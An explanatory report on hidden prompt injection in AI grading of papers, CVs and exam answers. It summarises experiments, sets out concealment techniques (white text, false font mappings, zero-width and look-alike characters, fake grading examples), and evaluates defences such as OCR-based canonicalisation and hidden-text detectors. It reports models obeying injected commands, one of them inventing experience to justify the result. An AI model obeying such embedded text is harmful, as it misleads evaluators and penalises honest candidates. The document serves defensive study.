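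Other wordings also worked on GPT-4o. Collu and colleagues' most effective prompt raised the model's average rating across 26 rejected papers from 7.9 to 9.8 out of 10. The researchers ran these trials by hand, using four review requests that academics had written for them. They used the ordinary chat interface, so the files were read in the same way as they would be for a careless reviewer. In smaller tests with two papers, the same prompt raised ratings from 6.4 to 9.4 on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but only from 7.2 to 7.8 on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

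Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, compared 13 models and 15 kinds of insertion. Their 200 documents included rejected papers, accepted papers and 30 blank conference templates. The most effective insertion raised the acceptance rate of Mistral Small, an open model, by 86 percentage points. None of the 15 led GPT-5 to accept more papers. The largest increase was 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is one paper in Haiku's sample of 50.

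Size did not explain the differences among the open models. Qwen3 30B resisted most insertions, while Gemma 3 27B, almost as large, was among the most vulnerable. Some insertions backfired. One cut the acceptance rate of Falcon 3, another open model, by 33 points, so an author who hides text without knowing which model will grade it can hurt their own chances.

### Experiments on CVs and exam answers

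Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested several kinds of hidden content in CVs, including the lists of keywords that real applicants favour. They took 150 pairs of job advertisements and candidate profiles from LinkedIn data and asked models to rate each pair as no match, a potential match or a strong match. Their attack success rate is the share of candidates who moved up at least one category. The table shows this rate as a percentage for four of their twelve model configurations.

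| Hidden content | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 6.6 | 13.5 | 9.1 | 93.7 |
| Invented experience | 40.0 | 28.9 | 16.6 | 97.1 |
| Instruction to the model | 12.6 | 39.0 | 20.6 | 92.3 |
| Altered job requirements | 97.5 | 33.0 | 38.1 | 95.9 |

False job requirements were usually the most effective. Keywords were the least effective in most configurations, although hidden skills were the most common insertion in the hireEZ data. Applicants may be relying on a weak method, but the experiment doesn't settle this. In many real systems, software matches keywords before a language model judges the application, and Mu and colleagues did not test that stage. Their hidden text also reached the models with its styling code and with labels such as "hidden skills", which could have made it easier to recognise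 as manipulation. Ordinary text extraction from a PDF would have removed the styling.

On GPT-5 mini, the average success rate fell from about 95 per cent with minimal reasoning to about 21 per cent with high reasoning. With minimal reasoning, all four kinds of content worked almost equally well, which suggests that the model was reacting to nearly any addition.

Mu and colleagues also asked three people with hiring experience to rate some of the pairs, and they unanimously rejected 19. Without hidden content, the models rated about 5 per cent of these candidates as potential or strong matches. With it, the share rose to 42 per cent, averaged over models and types of insertion. The sample is small, but it shows that hidden content can promote clearly unsuitable candidates as well as borderline ones.

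More reasoning does not always protect a model from hidden commands. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, both the standard and reasoning versions of Qwen3 30B chose the computational linguist when the CVs were clean, but recommended the supermarket cashier after a hidden command was added. The standard version justified its choice by inventing experience with Python, which a recruiter could have checked against the CV. The reasoning version argued that a native German speaker would fit in better at the company's Mannheim office, which is harder to disprove. This was a qualitative case study of one model family, so it shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

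Barach reports that hidden content manipulated an undefended screening pipeline in every case. That result is weak evidence about real graders, because the "model" in the test was a program designed to obey certain phrases.

Attacks in exam answers have had high success rates on somewhat newer models. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) used 30 questions in four subjects, with 100 genuine student answers to each question. They added text to the answers without hiding it in a file, and counted an attack as successful if it raised the mark. The average success rate across five models and three kinds of attack was 56.9 per cent.

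Hand-written instructions led Gemini 3 Flash to give higher marks in 84 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the subject, with average gains of 20 to 76 per cent of the full scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave higher marks in fewer than 10 per cent of cases under direct instructions, and its average mark sometimes fell. It was much more vulnerable to a long series of invented grading examples in which every answer, good or bad, received full marks. These examples raised Claude's marks in 40 per cent of cases even when the grader's prompt included a warning. Li and colleagues think such examples work because teachers often give graders real ones to calibrate their marking.

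### Why do the results differ so much?

GPT-5 mini appears in four of these experiments, and the results range from no effect to complete control.

| Experiment | Task | What counts | Result for GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keuper | Conference reviews | Positive ratings | Up from 54 to 100 per cent |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Conference reviews | Change in acceptance rate | None |
| Mu and colleagues | CV screening | Candidates who move up a category | About 21 or 95 per cent, depending on reasoning |
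| Li and colleagues | Exam answers | Marks that rise after hand-written instructions | 64 to 99 per cent, depending on the subject |

Part of the difference comes from what each experiment counts as success. Li and colleagues count any increase in the mark, however small, and a model that grades the same answer twice will sometimes give a higher mark the second time by chance. Sahoo and colleagues measure the acceptance rate, which changes only when a paper crosses a threshold. Some of their insertions raised GPT-5 mini's scores by up to 1.8 points out of 35, but not enough to change any decision.

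The grading task may also matter. Keuper put the insertion before the paper and asked for a few overall ratings. Sahoo and colleagues put theirs at the end of the last page and made the model justify a separate score on each of seven criteria. A model that has to justify every score might be less likely to give a weak paper full marks, although neither experiment isolated this effect.

Another cause is the route from the file to the model. Keuper added white text and tiny text to a conference paper and checked which tools passed it on. ChatGPT and PyMuPDF, a common extraction library, passed on both kinds, while Gemini's web chat passed on neither. Mistral OCR, a commercial document reader, passed on the hidden text when it received the PDF but not when it received pictures of the pages. The same hidden sentence would therefore have influenced the review through one route but not the other.

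Many success rates leave out the extraction step. Wanjura, Keuper, Mu, Li and their respective colleagues all put the insertion directly into the model's input, at least in their main trials. Their figures therefore show what happens after successful extraction, and a hidden line in a real file is less likely to work wherever the ingestion software removes it.

Wording explains why the prompts from real preprints had no effect on GPT-4o while those written by Collu and colleagues did. The team thinks the real prompts failed partly because they contradicted the reviewer's request for both strengths and weaknesses. Length can also help. A 155-word prompt from an earlier academic paper raised GPT-4o's ratings, which fits the Wharton finding that long injections work better than short ones.

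Whether models comply also depends on the request. When Agarwal and colleagues hid ICML's request in PDFs, asking for two random phrases to be included in the review, most frontier models complied more than 80 per cent of the time. By contrast, the frontier models tested at Wharton mostly ignored demands for full marks. A model could include the phrases and still write an honest review, but obeying a demand for full marks would mean abandoning the model's task, and developers have trained models to recognise such demands.

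Collu and colleagues found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. They hid a request in papers for GPT-4o to mention an irrelevant mathematical theorem in its review. The model did so in 35 per cent of trials overall. It was more likely to comply when the request suited the paper, with rates of 80 per cent for one highly theoretical paper and 3 per cent for one with little theory.

The low figures from Wharton therefore do not show that frontier models ignore instructions in a submission, since the models may refuse crude ones and follow those that seem compatible with the task. ICML provides direct evidence that hidden text changed what models wrote in a real evaluation. The organisers found the hidden phrases in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of all reviews, by people who had agreed not to use LLMs. However, the phrases were not meant to alter scores.

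### What about the models of late 2026?

The newest graders in these experiments date from early 2026 or earlier, and their makers have since released several stronger models. The closest evidence on newer models comes from general prompt-injection tests. In the results Schneier reported, attacks rarely succeeded against Claude Opus 5 but succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol. A grader built on a leading model of late 2026 would probably resist a blunt demand for full marks better than most of the models above, but the choice of model would still matter.

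There is no sign of similar progress against data injection, which makes up most of what applicants hide. Even the newest models in the Office-file tests described earlier could not detect when the extracted text was misleading.

Many organisations will not grade with the strongest models. A company that screens thousands of CVs has a reason to choose a small model or a low reasoning setting, because both are cheaper. GPT-4o mini at Wharton and GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning in the CV experiment were among the easiest graders to manipulate.

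## How does canonicalisation work, and what can it guarantee?

Canonicalisation changes what the grader receives, so it does not depend on the grader's judgement. Software can produce the standard form in three ways. Text cleaning extracts the characters from a file and deletes those that a reader would not see. Page transcription renders each page as an image, then uses OCR to convert it to text. Image-only grading also renders each page, but passes the images directly to a vision-language model. The last two methods never use the file's internal text, so they can offer a guarantee that text cleaning cannot.

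### Text cleaning

Barach's system cleans CVs written in HTML, the language of web pages. It discards everything that a browser would not draw, normalises the Unicode characters, and searches the remaining text for phrases addressed to the grader, such as demands for a score. It replaces each phrase with a marker so that a reviewer can see where it removed text. It then deletes any copies of its fixed delimiters from the CV, puts the CV between those delimiters, and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. Without that deletion, a candidate could end the data block early and write instructions after it.

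In the strict sense, canonicalisation includes only the two steps that depend on what a reader can see, which are discarding content a browser would not display and normalising Unicode. The phrase search is not canonicalisation in this sense because it depends on what the text means.

As one of several operations in Unicode normalisation, Barach's software deletes every character in Unicode's format category, which includes zero-width spaces, soft hyphens, tag characters and the controls that reverse the direction of writing. Variation selectors, invisible characters that choose between versions of a symbol, are not in this category, so a filter for format characters alone leaves them in the text. The deletion has to come before the phrase search because a zero-width space inside a phrase would prevent a match.

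Another operation replaces unusual forms of a character with the ordinary one. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in web content, uses a standard procedure called NFKC for this. NFKC turns a double-width Latin letter into a normal one and splits a joined "fi" into two letters. The benchmark also relies on NFKC to counter look-alike letters, but NFKC doesn't replace the Cyrillic а with the Latin a because it treats them as different letters. Replacing look-alikes requires a separate list of them, and Barach's software includes such a replacement step. NFKC can also damage visible content by turning 10² into 102.

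In Barach's test, all the steps before the delimiters still left 16.7 per cent of attacks effective. Three of the benchmark's nine techniques leave the injected sentence visible on the page: a plain note, a sentence with look-alike letters, and a sentence with zero-width characters scattered through it. One of the two sets of injected sentences consisted of paraphrases written to avoid the phrase search. If the benchmark used both sets equally, visible paraphrases made up 3/9 × 1/2 of the attacks, or 16.7 per cent, the same share that stayed effective. The software therefore probably removed everything that a reader could not see. But the test covered only 104 documents and used a simulated model.

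PDFs are much harder to clean than HTML. To determine whether a reader can see a line of text, the software has to track the text's colour, size, position, transparency and layer, and anything drawn over it later. It also has to check the background, because many CVs have the applicant's name in white on a dark banner, and a rule that deletes all white text would delete the name. A cleaner that handled every case correctly would in effect be a renderer. Existing filters, such as the one that Liu and Ming tested, handle far fewer cases.

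Even a perfect visibility filter would still miss the semantic overrides, reading-order splits and font-decoding splits, because they involve no hidden text. Text cleaning therefore suits formats that display the same characters the file stores, such as plain text and simple HTML.

Mu and colleagues recommend this design for CV screening, with two refinements. The software should keep only markup on an approved list, so it drops unfamiliar features by default. The employer should also store both the original file and the cleaned text, so that someone can later check what the software removed.

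### Page transcription

In page transcription, a renderer with fixed settings and a fixed set of fonts draws every page at the same resolution and saves the images. The system then sets the original file aside. An OCR program reads each image, works out the order of columns and tables from their positions, and writes out the text. The grader receives this text and nothing else from the submission.

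Running OCR on an image of each page closes all four kinds of gap in PDFs. OCR reads shapes, so a false ToUnicode table or ActualText entry has no effect on it. Hidden text doesn't appear in the image. Text still displays correctly when its font lacks the information needed for extraction, and the order in which the file stores its words no longer matters. OCR may still read two columns in the wrong order, but the cause is the visible layout, which a human reviewer can inspect. Invisible characters disappear, and a Cyrillic а comes out the same as a Latin a if the font draws them identically.

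The OCR program must receive the images and not the original file. Some products sold as OCR also read a PDF's internal text, as Mistral OCR apparently did in Keuper's tests.

Page transcription is slow compared with ordinary extraction. When Liu and Ming rendered their collection of academic papers and ran the open-source OCR program Tesseract on them, each paper took more than 20 seconds on average. At that speed, one computer would need over five days to process a conference's 23,000 submissions. Thirty computers could finish in a few hours, which is manageable for a conference, but a free chat service might avoid transcription because of the computation it requires.

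The remaining problems are OCR mistakes, text so faint that only software can read it, and plainly visible attacks. For example, a visible instruction to award full marks still reaches the grader as ordinary text.

### Image-only grading

Image-only grading closes the same gaps as page transcription, because in both cases the model receives only what the renderer drew. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), which attacked AI reviewers with small white text at the bottom of a paper's last page, treats systems that read page images as immune to its attack.

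The main advantage of rendering a document as an image, rather than transcribing it, is some protection against visible instructions. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) found that models are less likely to obey an instruction in an image than the same instruction in text. They tested ten models on untrusted documents converted into pictures of black text on a white background. The injected text tried to make each model take an unauthorised action, such as transferring money. For fixed attacks in documents supplied by a user, the success rate fell from 75 per cent to zero against GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100 to 64 per cent against Grok 4.3.

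The protection also varied by model when the researchers pooled attacks from two automated methods and seven human experts. They counted a case as a success for the attackers if any attack worked. Rendering cut the attack success rate from 97.6 to 9.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100 to 97.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues think the difference arises because developers teach models to follow instructions mainly through text. After they trained three open models on harmless instructions in images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. The advantage could therefore shrink as developers train models to work from screenshots.

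*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares how six models respond to the same documents and commands presented as text and as images. Some commands were to add a marker to the answer, and others were to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The table shows the percentage of cases in which three of the models followed the commands.

| Model | Add a marker: text | Add a marker: image | Replace the answer: text | Replace the answer: image |
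|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 5.0 | 98.7 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 | 47.3 | 30.6 | 0.2 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Replacing an answer is closer to what a cheating applicant wants, because an instruction to give full marks also overrides the user's request. An employer who tested Qwen only with markers would have concluded that images were safe.

Rendering settings also affected how often Qwen followed replacement commands. Enlarging the type from 20 to 32 pixels raised the rate by more than 25 percentage points, and so did widening the page image from 704 to 1,280 pixels. The applicant chooses the type size, and the operator chooses the resolution. Coarse images gave some protection but also made Qwen's answers on clean documents less accurate.

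Liu, Xu and colleagues also gave Qwen OCR transcripts of the same pages, and it obeyed the commands far more often than when it saw the pages themselves. This is the most direct evidence for choosing images over transcripts. However, weak models can do worse with images when a question requires them to combine two passages. On these questions, Qwen's score from images was only 62 per cent of its score from text, while Haiku 5.5, Gemini and GLM-5.3-Flash did no worse with images. Grading often requires combining passages, for instance when a skill is in one part of a CV and the job that supports it is in another.

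Both experiments drew text as an image, which is different from rendering a submission. If a submission hides a list of skills in white text and an extractor returns that list, drawing the extracted text in black makes the list legible to the model. Converting a submission to an image removes hidden content only if the software renders the original page.

### One CV through all three designs

Suppose Jordan Chen, the fictional data engineer from Barach's example, submits a PDF that looks to a recruiter like an ordinary CV listing Python, SQL and 2 years of experience. The file also contains a list of extra skills in white text. The font for the experience line has a false ToUnicode table, which maps the shape 2 to the digit 9. The word "Python" contains a zero-width space, perhaps left over from copying it from a website.

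| On the page | Plain extraction | Text cleaning | Page transcription | Image-only grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, SQL | "Python" with an invisible break, SQL | Python, SQL | Python, SQL | Picture of "Python, SQL" |
| Blank space | Spark, Kubernetes, Airflow | Nothing, if the software compares text and background colours | Nothing | Blank space |
| 2 years of experience | 9 years of experience | 9 years of experience | 2 years of experience | Picture of "2 years of experience" |

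After plain extraction, a keyword search for "Python" could miss the broken word, which would harm Jordan. Text cleaning repairs the word and removes the list in white text. It keeps the false 9, because the extracted data shows it as an ordinary visible character. The cleaned CV may now deceive a grader more effectively than the original, because it keeps the false number without the suspicious list. The font check that Markwood and colleagues proposed would catch the 9, but it relies on rendering.

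Page transcription and image-only grading both give the grader the 2, provided that the OCR program or the model reads the digit correctly.

### Same page, same grade

The guarantee for page transcription and image-only grading follows from a short argument. Let D be a submission, R(D) the page images that the renderer produces from it, and O the transcription step. The canonical form of the submission is

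C(D) = O(R(D)).

In image-only grading there is no transcription, so O leaves the images unchanged. The grader G reads the canonical form together with the employer's fixed instructions. Both O and G may behave randomly, as language models usually do. The probability that submission D receives grade g is

P(g | D) = Σₜ P(G(t) = g) × P(O(R(D)) = t),

where the sum runs over every possible canonical form t. The right-hand side depends on the file only through R(D). If two files D₁ and D₂ have identical page images, then R(D₁) = R(D₂), every term in the sum is the same for both, and both files have the same chance of each grade.

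Let D₁ be an honest CV and D₂ a copy with hidden text that changes no pixel. The hidden text cannot raise the expected score or the chance of an interview. This holds for both instruction injection and data injection, with any wording and any model, cheap or expensive. It also holds if the OCR program makes mistakes, because it makes them with the same probability on both files.

The guarantee concerns probabilities, so two identical submissions can still get different marks, just as one submission can if the model grades it twice. Text cleaning has no such guarantee because its output depends on the file's internal data. A copy of Jordan's CV with a font that displays every character correctly would look identical to the recruiter, but its cleaned text would contain a 2 where the original's contains a 9.

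### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation compares files as the system's renderer draws them, but a recruiter may open the same file in a different program and see a different page. In 82 of Liu and Ming's groups of artificial test files, PDF programs extracted the same text but drew visibly different pages. PDF layers can also differ between the screen and a printout, and a Word file's layout can change when a font is missing.

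An applicant could exploit such a difference to show the recruiter one page and the grader another. The operator can prevent this by giving human reviewers the same page images that the grader or the OCR program receives. The recruiter then sees what the system graded, however the original file displays in other programs.

The derivation also assumes that the grader receives only C(D) from the submission. A file name breaks this assumption if the software includes it in the prompt, because the applicant chose it. Metadata, files attached inside a PDF, and links that an agent can follow also break it. The operator can prevent this by renaming each submission with a random number and discarding everything except the page images.

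Extracting a PDF's internal text is the most common extra route. Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that many deployed systems use this text and run OCR only as a fallback. If the software runs OCR only on files without usable internal text, an applicant can avoid OCR by including some. In Liu and Ming's tests, Gemini 3's web chat seemed to do the reverse, reading pages as images until the file became too long. To keep the guarantee, a system has to reject a file it cannot render, or send it to a person, instead of falling back to extraction.

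Finally, the page images have to match exactly. Almost-white text changes the pixels even if no reader notices it, and the derivation then implies nothing about the grades. It does not even limit how much they differ, because a tiny change in an image can make an OCR program produce a different word. Resolution affects which files match, because very small text can vanish at a low resolution and reappear at a higher one. An operator who increases the resolution to help the model read footnotes may therefore also make previously invisible text readable.

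### Soundness and completeness

Software can treat identical pages equally and still read them incorrectly. For example, software that converted every submission to a blank page would satisfy the guarantee. Liu and Ming define two conditions for correct reading. Let V(D) be the set of claims a person can see in document D, and Xₑ(D) the set of claims in the text that extractor e produces from D.

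- Soundness requires that Xₑ(D) contain no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- Completeness requires that Xₑ(D) leave out no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the result of the task.

A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it would change the result, which in grading is the grade. The skills in white text and the false 9 in Jordan's CV violate soundness, while an extractor that skips a text box of qualifications violates completeness. Liu and Ming also apply these conditions to the model's answer, since a model can misreport text that it received correctly.

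Liu and Ming left out the question of whether models obey malicious instructions, and a hidden line such as "give full marks" makes no claim about the applicant. For grading, the conditions should therefore extend to any hidden content that could change the grade.

A canonicaliser that outputs blank pages is sound, since it adds no claims, but it is far from complete. An OCR program that reads 7.9 as 9.7 is unsound, even if it treats every copy of the page the same way. Page transcription and image-only grading guarantee that hidden content has no influence, but their soundness and completeness depend on how well the software reads. An operator can prove the guarantee from the system's design, but has to measure reading errors on real documents.

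### What happens to a PDF uploaded to a model provider?

The documentation of the three main providers shows that a vision-language model does not grade an ordinary PDF upload as a person sees the page, though an employer might assume that it does.

According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, its API extracts text and page images from a PDF and sends both to the model. Developers can set the level of image detail, but this does not remove the extracted text. For Word files and presentations, the API sends only text. OpenAI advises developers to convert such files to PDF if charts matter, which gives the model page images but also another copy of the text.

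Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the same combination, in which the system converts each page to an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it. Google's *Document understanding* emphasises that Gemini reads PDFs through vision, but adds that the Gemini 3 models also receive the text embedded in the file. Google does not charge for the tokens from this text, so a developer who looks only at the bill could miss that the model receives it. Gemini reads other kinds of file as plain text.

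All three services therefore give the model an input that can contain hidden content. Including page images does not remove this risk. By OpenAI's account, GPT-5.4 had both text and images, but it was still exposed to most of Liu and Ming's gaps. When a page's text and image disagree, the model cannot reliably determine which one the employer trusts.

Providers send both extracted text and images for good reason: the text helps a model copy long numbers exactly, while the images preserve charts and layout. An employer who wants the guarantee can render the pages first and upload them as image files. A new PDF made only from those images would also work, because it would contain no internal text to extract.

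### Two systems in use

The legal software company Thomson Reuters presents page transcription as a defence against hidden prompts. Its *When a filing says one thing to the judge* discusses *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut case in which a person without a lawyer put instructions in tiny white text in a court filing, telling any AI system to favour their side. A human reader found the instructions, and Judge Walter Spader compared them to a private message to the court that the other side could not see.

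Thomson Reuters says that its legal assistant CoCounsel processes imported Word and PDF files with OCR, so that hidden instructions never reach the model. This design fits the problem and would work equally well for job applications, but the company published no test results with its statement. The company also says that OCR captures only what the human eye can see, which is too strong, since OCR software may read text too faint for a person to notice.

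The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26) used a similar conversion for a different purpose. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes how the conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled review by GPT-5. The review software converted every paper to structured text with olmOCR, an OCR model for PDFs, because GPT-5 had misread equations and tables when it received only the PDF.

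The purpose was therefore accuracy, and AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* gives the same reason. AAAI addresses hidden prompts separately, saying that other safeguards detect and flag attacks and that it tested the system against known attacks.

The review system also gave GPT-5 the PDF along with the OCR text. The preparation step had changed the resolution of images in the PDF, but Biswas and colleagues note that OpenAI's service extracts a PDF's text as well as its page images. GPT-5 therefore received the OCR text, the extracted text and the page images, and white text could still reach it through the extracted text. Authors had less to gain from hiding text than in most grading systems, because the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and human reviewers made the decisions. To use the same software as a canonicalisation defence, the organisers would have had to withhold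 the PDF from GPT-5, make sure that olmOCR read only page images, and accept any remaining transcription errors.

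## Can hidden content be detected reliably enough to act against an applicant?

An operator that grades from page images, or from transcripts of them, does not need to know which submissions contained hidden text, because the text has no effect on the grade. But if the software discards the text without reporting it, an applicant risks nothing by trying to cheat. A university or conference that forbids manipulation can enforce its rule only if it finds the offenders.

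Detection can compare the page with the extracted text, as canonicalisation does, but its mistakes matter more. An applicant whose honest CV contains a stray line of white text loses nothing if a canonicaliser discards it, but may lose the job if a detector reports it as attempted fraud.

### PhantomLint

Murray's PhantomLint searches PDFs and web pages for hidden instructions. It first splits a document into blocks of text and looks for passages that resemble an instruction to a grader. By default, a small language model compares each passage with ten typical phrases, such as requests for a positive review. Each suspicious block then goes through the OCR consistency test:

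1. Find the smallest region of the page that contains the block.
2. Render that region as an image.
3. Run OCR on the image.
4. List the words that are in the block but missing from the OCR text.

If the list is empty, the block passes. Otherwise PhantomLint reports the missing words that overlap with the suspicious passage. The region has to be small because a page may also contain a visible copy of the hidden phrase, as Murray's own paper does. If PhantomLint compared whole pages, it could match the hidden copy with the visible one and report nothing.

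The test works the same way however the author hid the text. Murray built 26 files that used nine kinds of concealment, and PhantomLint found the hidden prompt in every one. It also found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that contained one, including 65 CVs and 42 preprints, and flagged none of six documents with visible prompts.

The perfect score on real documents probably overstates how well the tool would do on new submissions. Murray found most of the documents by searching Google for common wordings of hidden prompts, and the tool's list contains similar wordings. An instruction in unusual words might never reach the OCR test, and a hidden list of skills almost certainly would not. Running OCR on every block would check this text too, but it would take longer, and any misread word could lead to a false accusation.

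To measure false alarms, Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025. It flagged three, all wrongly, which is a low false-alarm rate of about 0.09 per cent. In two of them, OCR had misread letters from non-English alphabets, and the third had a long passage in very small type. Murray had chosen these papers because the organisers had reported hidden prompts among them. Either PhantomLint missed those prompts or the authors had deleted them from the final versions.

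The check took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, one laptop would take about 16 days to check 20,000 submissions, though several machines could share the work.

### The two hireEZ detectors

Zhang and colleagues wanted to find hidden skills as well as hidden instructions, so their detectors start from what is visible and consider the meaning afterwards. The Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD) applies four rules to each piece of text in a PDF. It treats the text as suspicious if any of these is true:

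- The font size is below 4 points.
- The text colour is within 15 units of the background colour, measured as the straight-line distance between their red, green and blue values.
- The rendered area is almost uniform, with a standard deviation in pixel intensity below 3.0.
- Less than 1.5 per cent of the pixels in the area differ from the background.

About 2 per cent of CVs contain something that breaks a rule. GPT-5 then reads only the suspicious excerpts and decides whether each looks like an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident. Those excerpts are the applicant's hidden text, so GPT-5 is itself open to prompt injection.

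The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA) uses GPT-5 instead of such rules. It gives the model images of all the pages and the complete extracted text, and asks which text is missing from the images and whether the difference looks deliberate. VDA can detect concealment that no rule covers, but it has trouble with long files. Some CVs of more than 20 pages exceeded its time limit, and it sometimes reported that plainly visible text was hidden.

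Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 CVs, and the researchers checked some of each group by hand.

| Flagged by | CVs | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| HCD only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| VDA only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks, Zhang and colleagues estimated each detector's precision, the share of flagged files that are truly manipulated, at 86.1 per cent for HCD and 92.7 per cent for VDA. HCD found more of the manipulated CVs, about 683 compared with 558. It was also much faster and cheaper, taking 1.35 seconds and costing $0.0001 per CV, while VDA took almost 25 seconds and cost $0.013. For the full collection of nearly 200,000 CVs, that comes to $20 for HCD and $2,680 for VDA. The researchers used HCD for their count.

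Most of HCD's false alarms came from decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by conversion software, and unusual headers and footers. "Confirmed" here means only that a person agreed that the text existed, was hard to see and looked like an attempt to influence screening. The CVs were anonymous, so nobody could ask the applicants about the text.

### Detectors that read only the extracted text

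Many detectors look for prompt injection only in text. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 CVs, 100 of them manipulated. The counts below follow from their reported precision and recall, where recall is the share of manipulated files that a detector flags.

| Detector | Manipulated CVs found (of 100) | Honest CVs flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 |
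| DataSentinel | 87 | More than 9,000 |

PromptArmor detected only 7 per cent of the manipulated CVs. DataSentinel detected most of them, but only by flagging nearly every CV. Its precision was 0.9 per cent, slightly lower than the 1 per cent it would have had by flagging them all.

PromptArmor and PromptGuard look for instructions, but most of the hidden text in the hireEZ data is data injection, which reads like any other part of a CV.

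Text-only detection can also miss hidden instructions. Thienpreecha and Subramanian ran PromptGuard on text extracted from PDFs whose hidden content was all instructions, and it detected only 25 per cent of the injected files.

### How many accusations would be wrong?

The answer depends on how many applicants cheat as well as on the detector. If p is the share of submissions that are manipulated, r is the detector's recall and f is the share of honest submissions it flags, then

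precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

HCD flagged 793 of the 62,029 CVs in the comparison, or about 128 in every 10,000. At its estimated precision, about 110 of those 128 were manipulated and 18 were honest. This puts f at only about 0.18 per cent, but the number of false alarms stays about the same when fewer applicants cheat. If one CV in 1,000 contained hidden text, HCD would find at most 10 manipulated CVs in 10,000 and still flag about 18 honest ones, so around two-thirds of the accusations would be wrong.

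An employer could choose to act only when both detectors flag a CV. This rule would have flagged 83 in every 10,000 CVs, and all 100 that the researchers checked from this group were manipulated. A sample of 100 cannot rule out an error rate of 2 or 3 per cent, but agreement between the detectors is far better evidence than a flag from HCD alone. However, the rule would have missed more than a quarter of the manipulated CVs that at least one detector found.

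Missing a file with hidden text matters less if the operator also uses page transcription or image-only grading, because the hidden text then doesn't raise the grade. The operator can therefore reserve accusations for the clearest cases.

### CrackedPDFs

Detectors often do well in tests because the manipulated files have something else in common, such as traces of the software that made them. CrackedPDFs, which Thienpreecha and Subramanian released in July 2026, is a benchmark designed to expose this. It contains 29,322 artificial PDFs made from 4,983 base documents. Each injected file has a matched harmless file from the same base document, and no base document appears in both the training and the test data.

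One model that only counted words got a perfect score, but an audit found that it relied partly on markers that the generating software had written around the hidden instructions. Real applicants would not include those markers, so the score is little evidence of how well the model would work on real submissions. Two models that used only the PDF's drawing commands did not rely on the markers, but they did poorly.

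Thienpreecha and Subramanian's best credible detector combined features of the drawing commands, such as text drawn off the page or in a tiny font, with extracted text from which they had removed the markers. It found 971 of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. It gave every injected file a higher suspicion score than its matched counterpart. When the researchers randomly shuffled the training labels, the detector performed no better than chance, as expected.

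These results look better than they would in a hiring system, because a third of the test files were injected. If only 1 per cent of files were injected and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would raise about 400 false alarms for every 100 injected files it found. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary CVs, because the paired results imply that nearly all the false alarms were on the matched harmless files, which resemble injected files more closely than a typical CV would.

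The detector also had trouble with unfamiliar techniques. In one test, it ranked pairs of files in which the injected file contained an acrostic, a message spelled out by initial letters. It put the injected file first only 42.4 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. With another technique, which builds text from tiny character shapes, it ranked every pair correctly but still classified files poorly at the test's threshold. An operator could not adjust the threshold for a technique they had never seen.

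Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that the detector would work on arbitrary real documents. Every test file was a single synthetic page, and no attacker tried to adapt to the detector. An OCR comparison relies on fewer assumptions about how content was hidden, but its errors also need to be measured on real submissions.

### What does a flag prove?

A correct flag proves that a file contains text a reader would not see. It does not show who put the text there or whether the applicant knew about it. The text may have come with a template, as the hireEZ researchers warned.

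However, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) quotes one of those researchers, Tianlong Chen, as saying that people can also find free templates made for generating hidden prompts. Using a template is therefore a possible excuse but not a complete one. The wording of the hidden text can help show where it came from. A generic list of office skills could have come with a template, but sentences from the job advertisement the applicant answered probably did not.

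A detector can measure whether text is visible but not what its author intended, and even an author who deliberately hides text may not be seeking a better grade. Murray found a preprint whose authors had tried to detect breaches of the review rules by hiding a request for AI reviewers to include a particular phrase. ICML's 2025 statement allowed this, but its rules for 2026 forbid all prompt injection, which they define as text inserted with the intention of manipulating LLMs.

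In a recent case, the authors removed any doubt by confirming that they had inserted hidden instructions in their paper, and the publisher, Taylor & Francis, then retracted it, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found the instructions by searching a preprint for the word "Ignore". They were in a tiny text box inside a figure, in the same colour as the graph, and asked for a balanced but ultimately good review. The text box was not in the journal version, so a scan of the published paper would have missed it.

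### When the organisers hide the text

In 2026, two large machine-learning conferences added hidden text to authors' papers to catch reviewers who gave papers to an LLM against the rules. Hidden text in a paper therefore does not prove that the author put it there.

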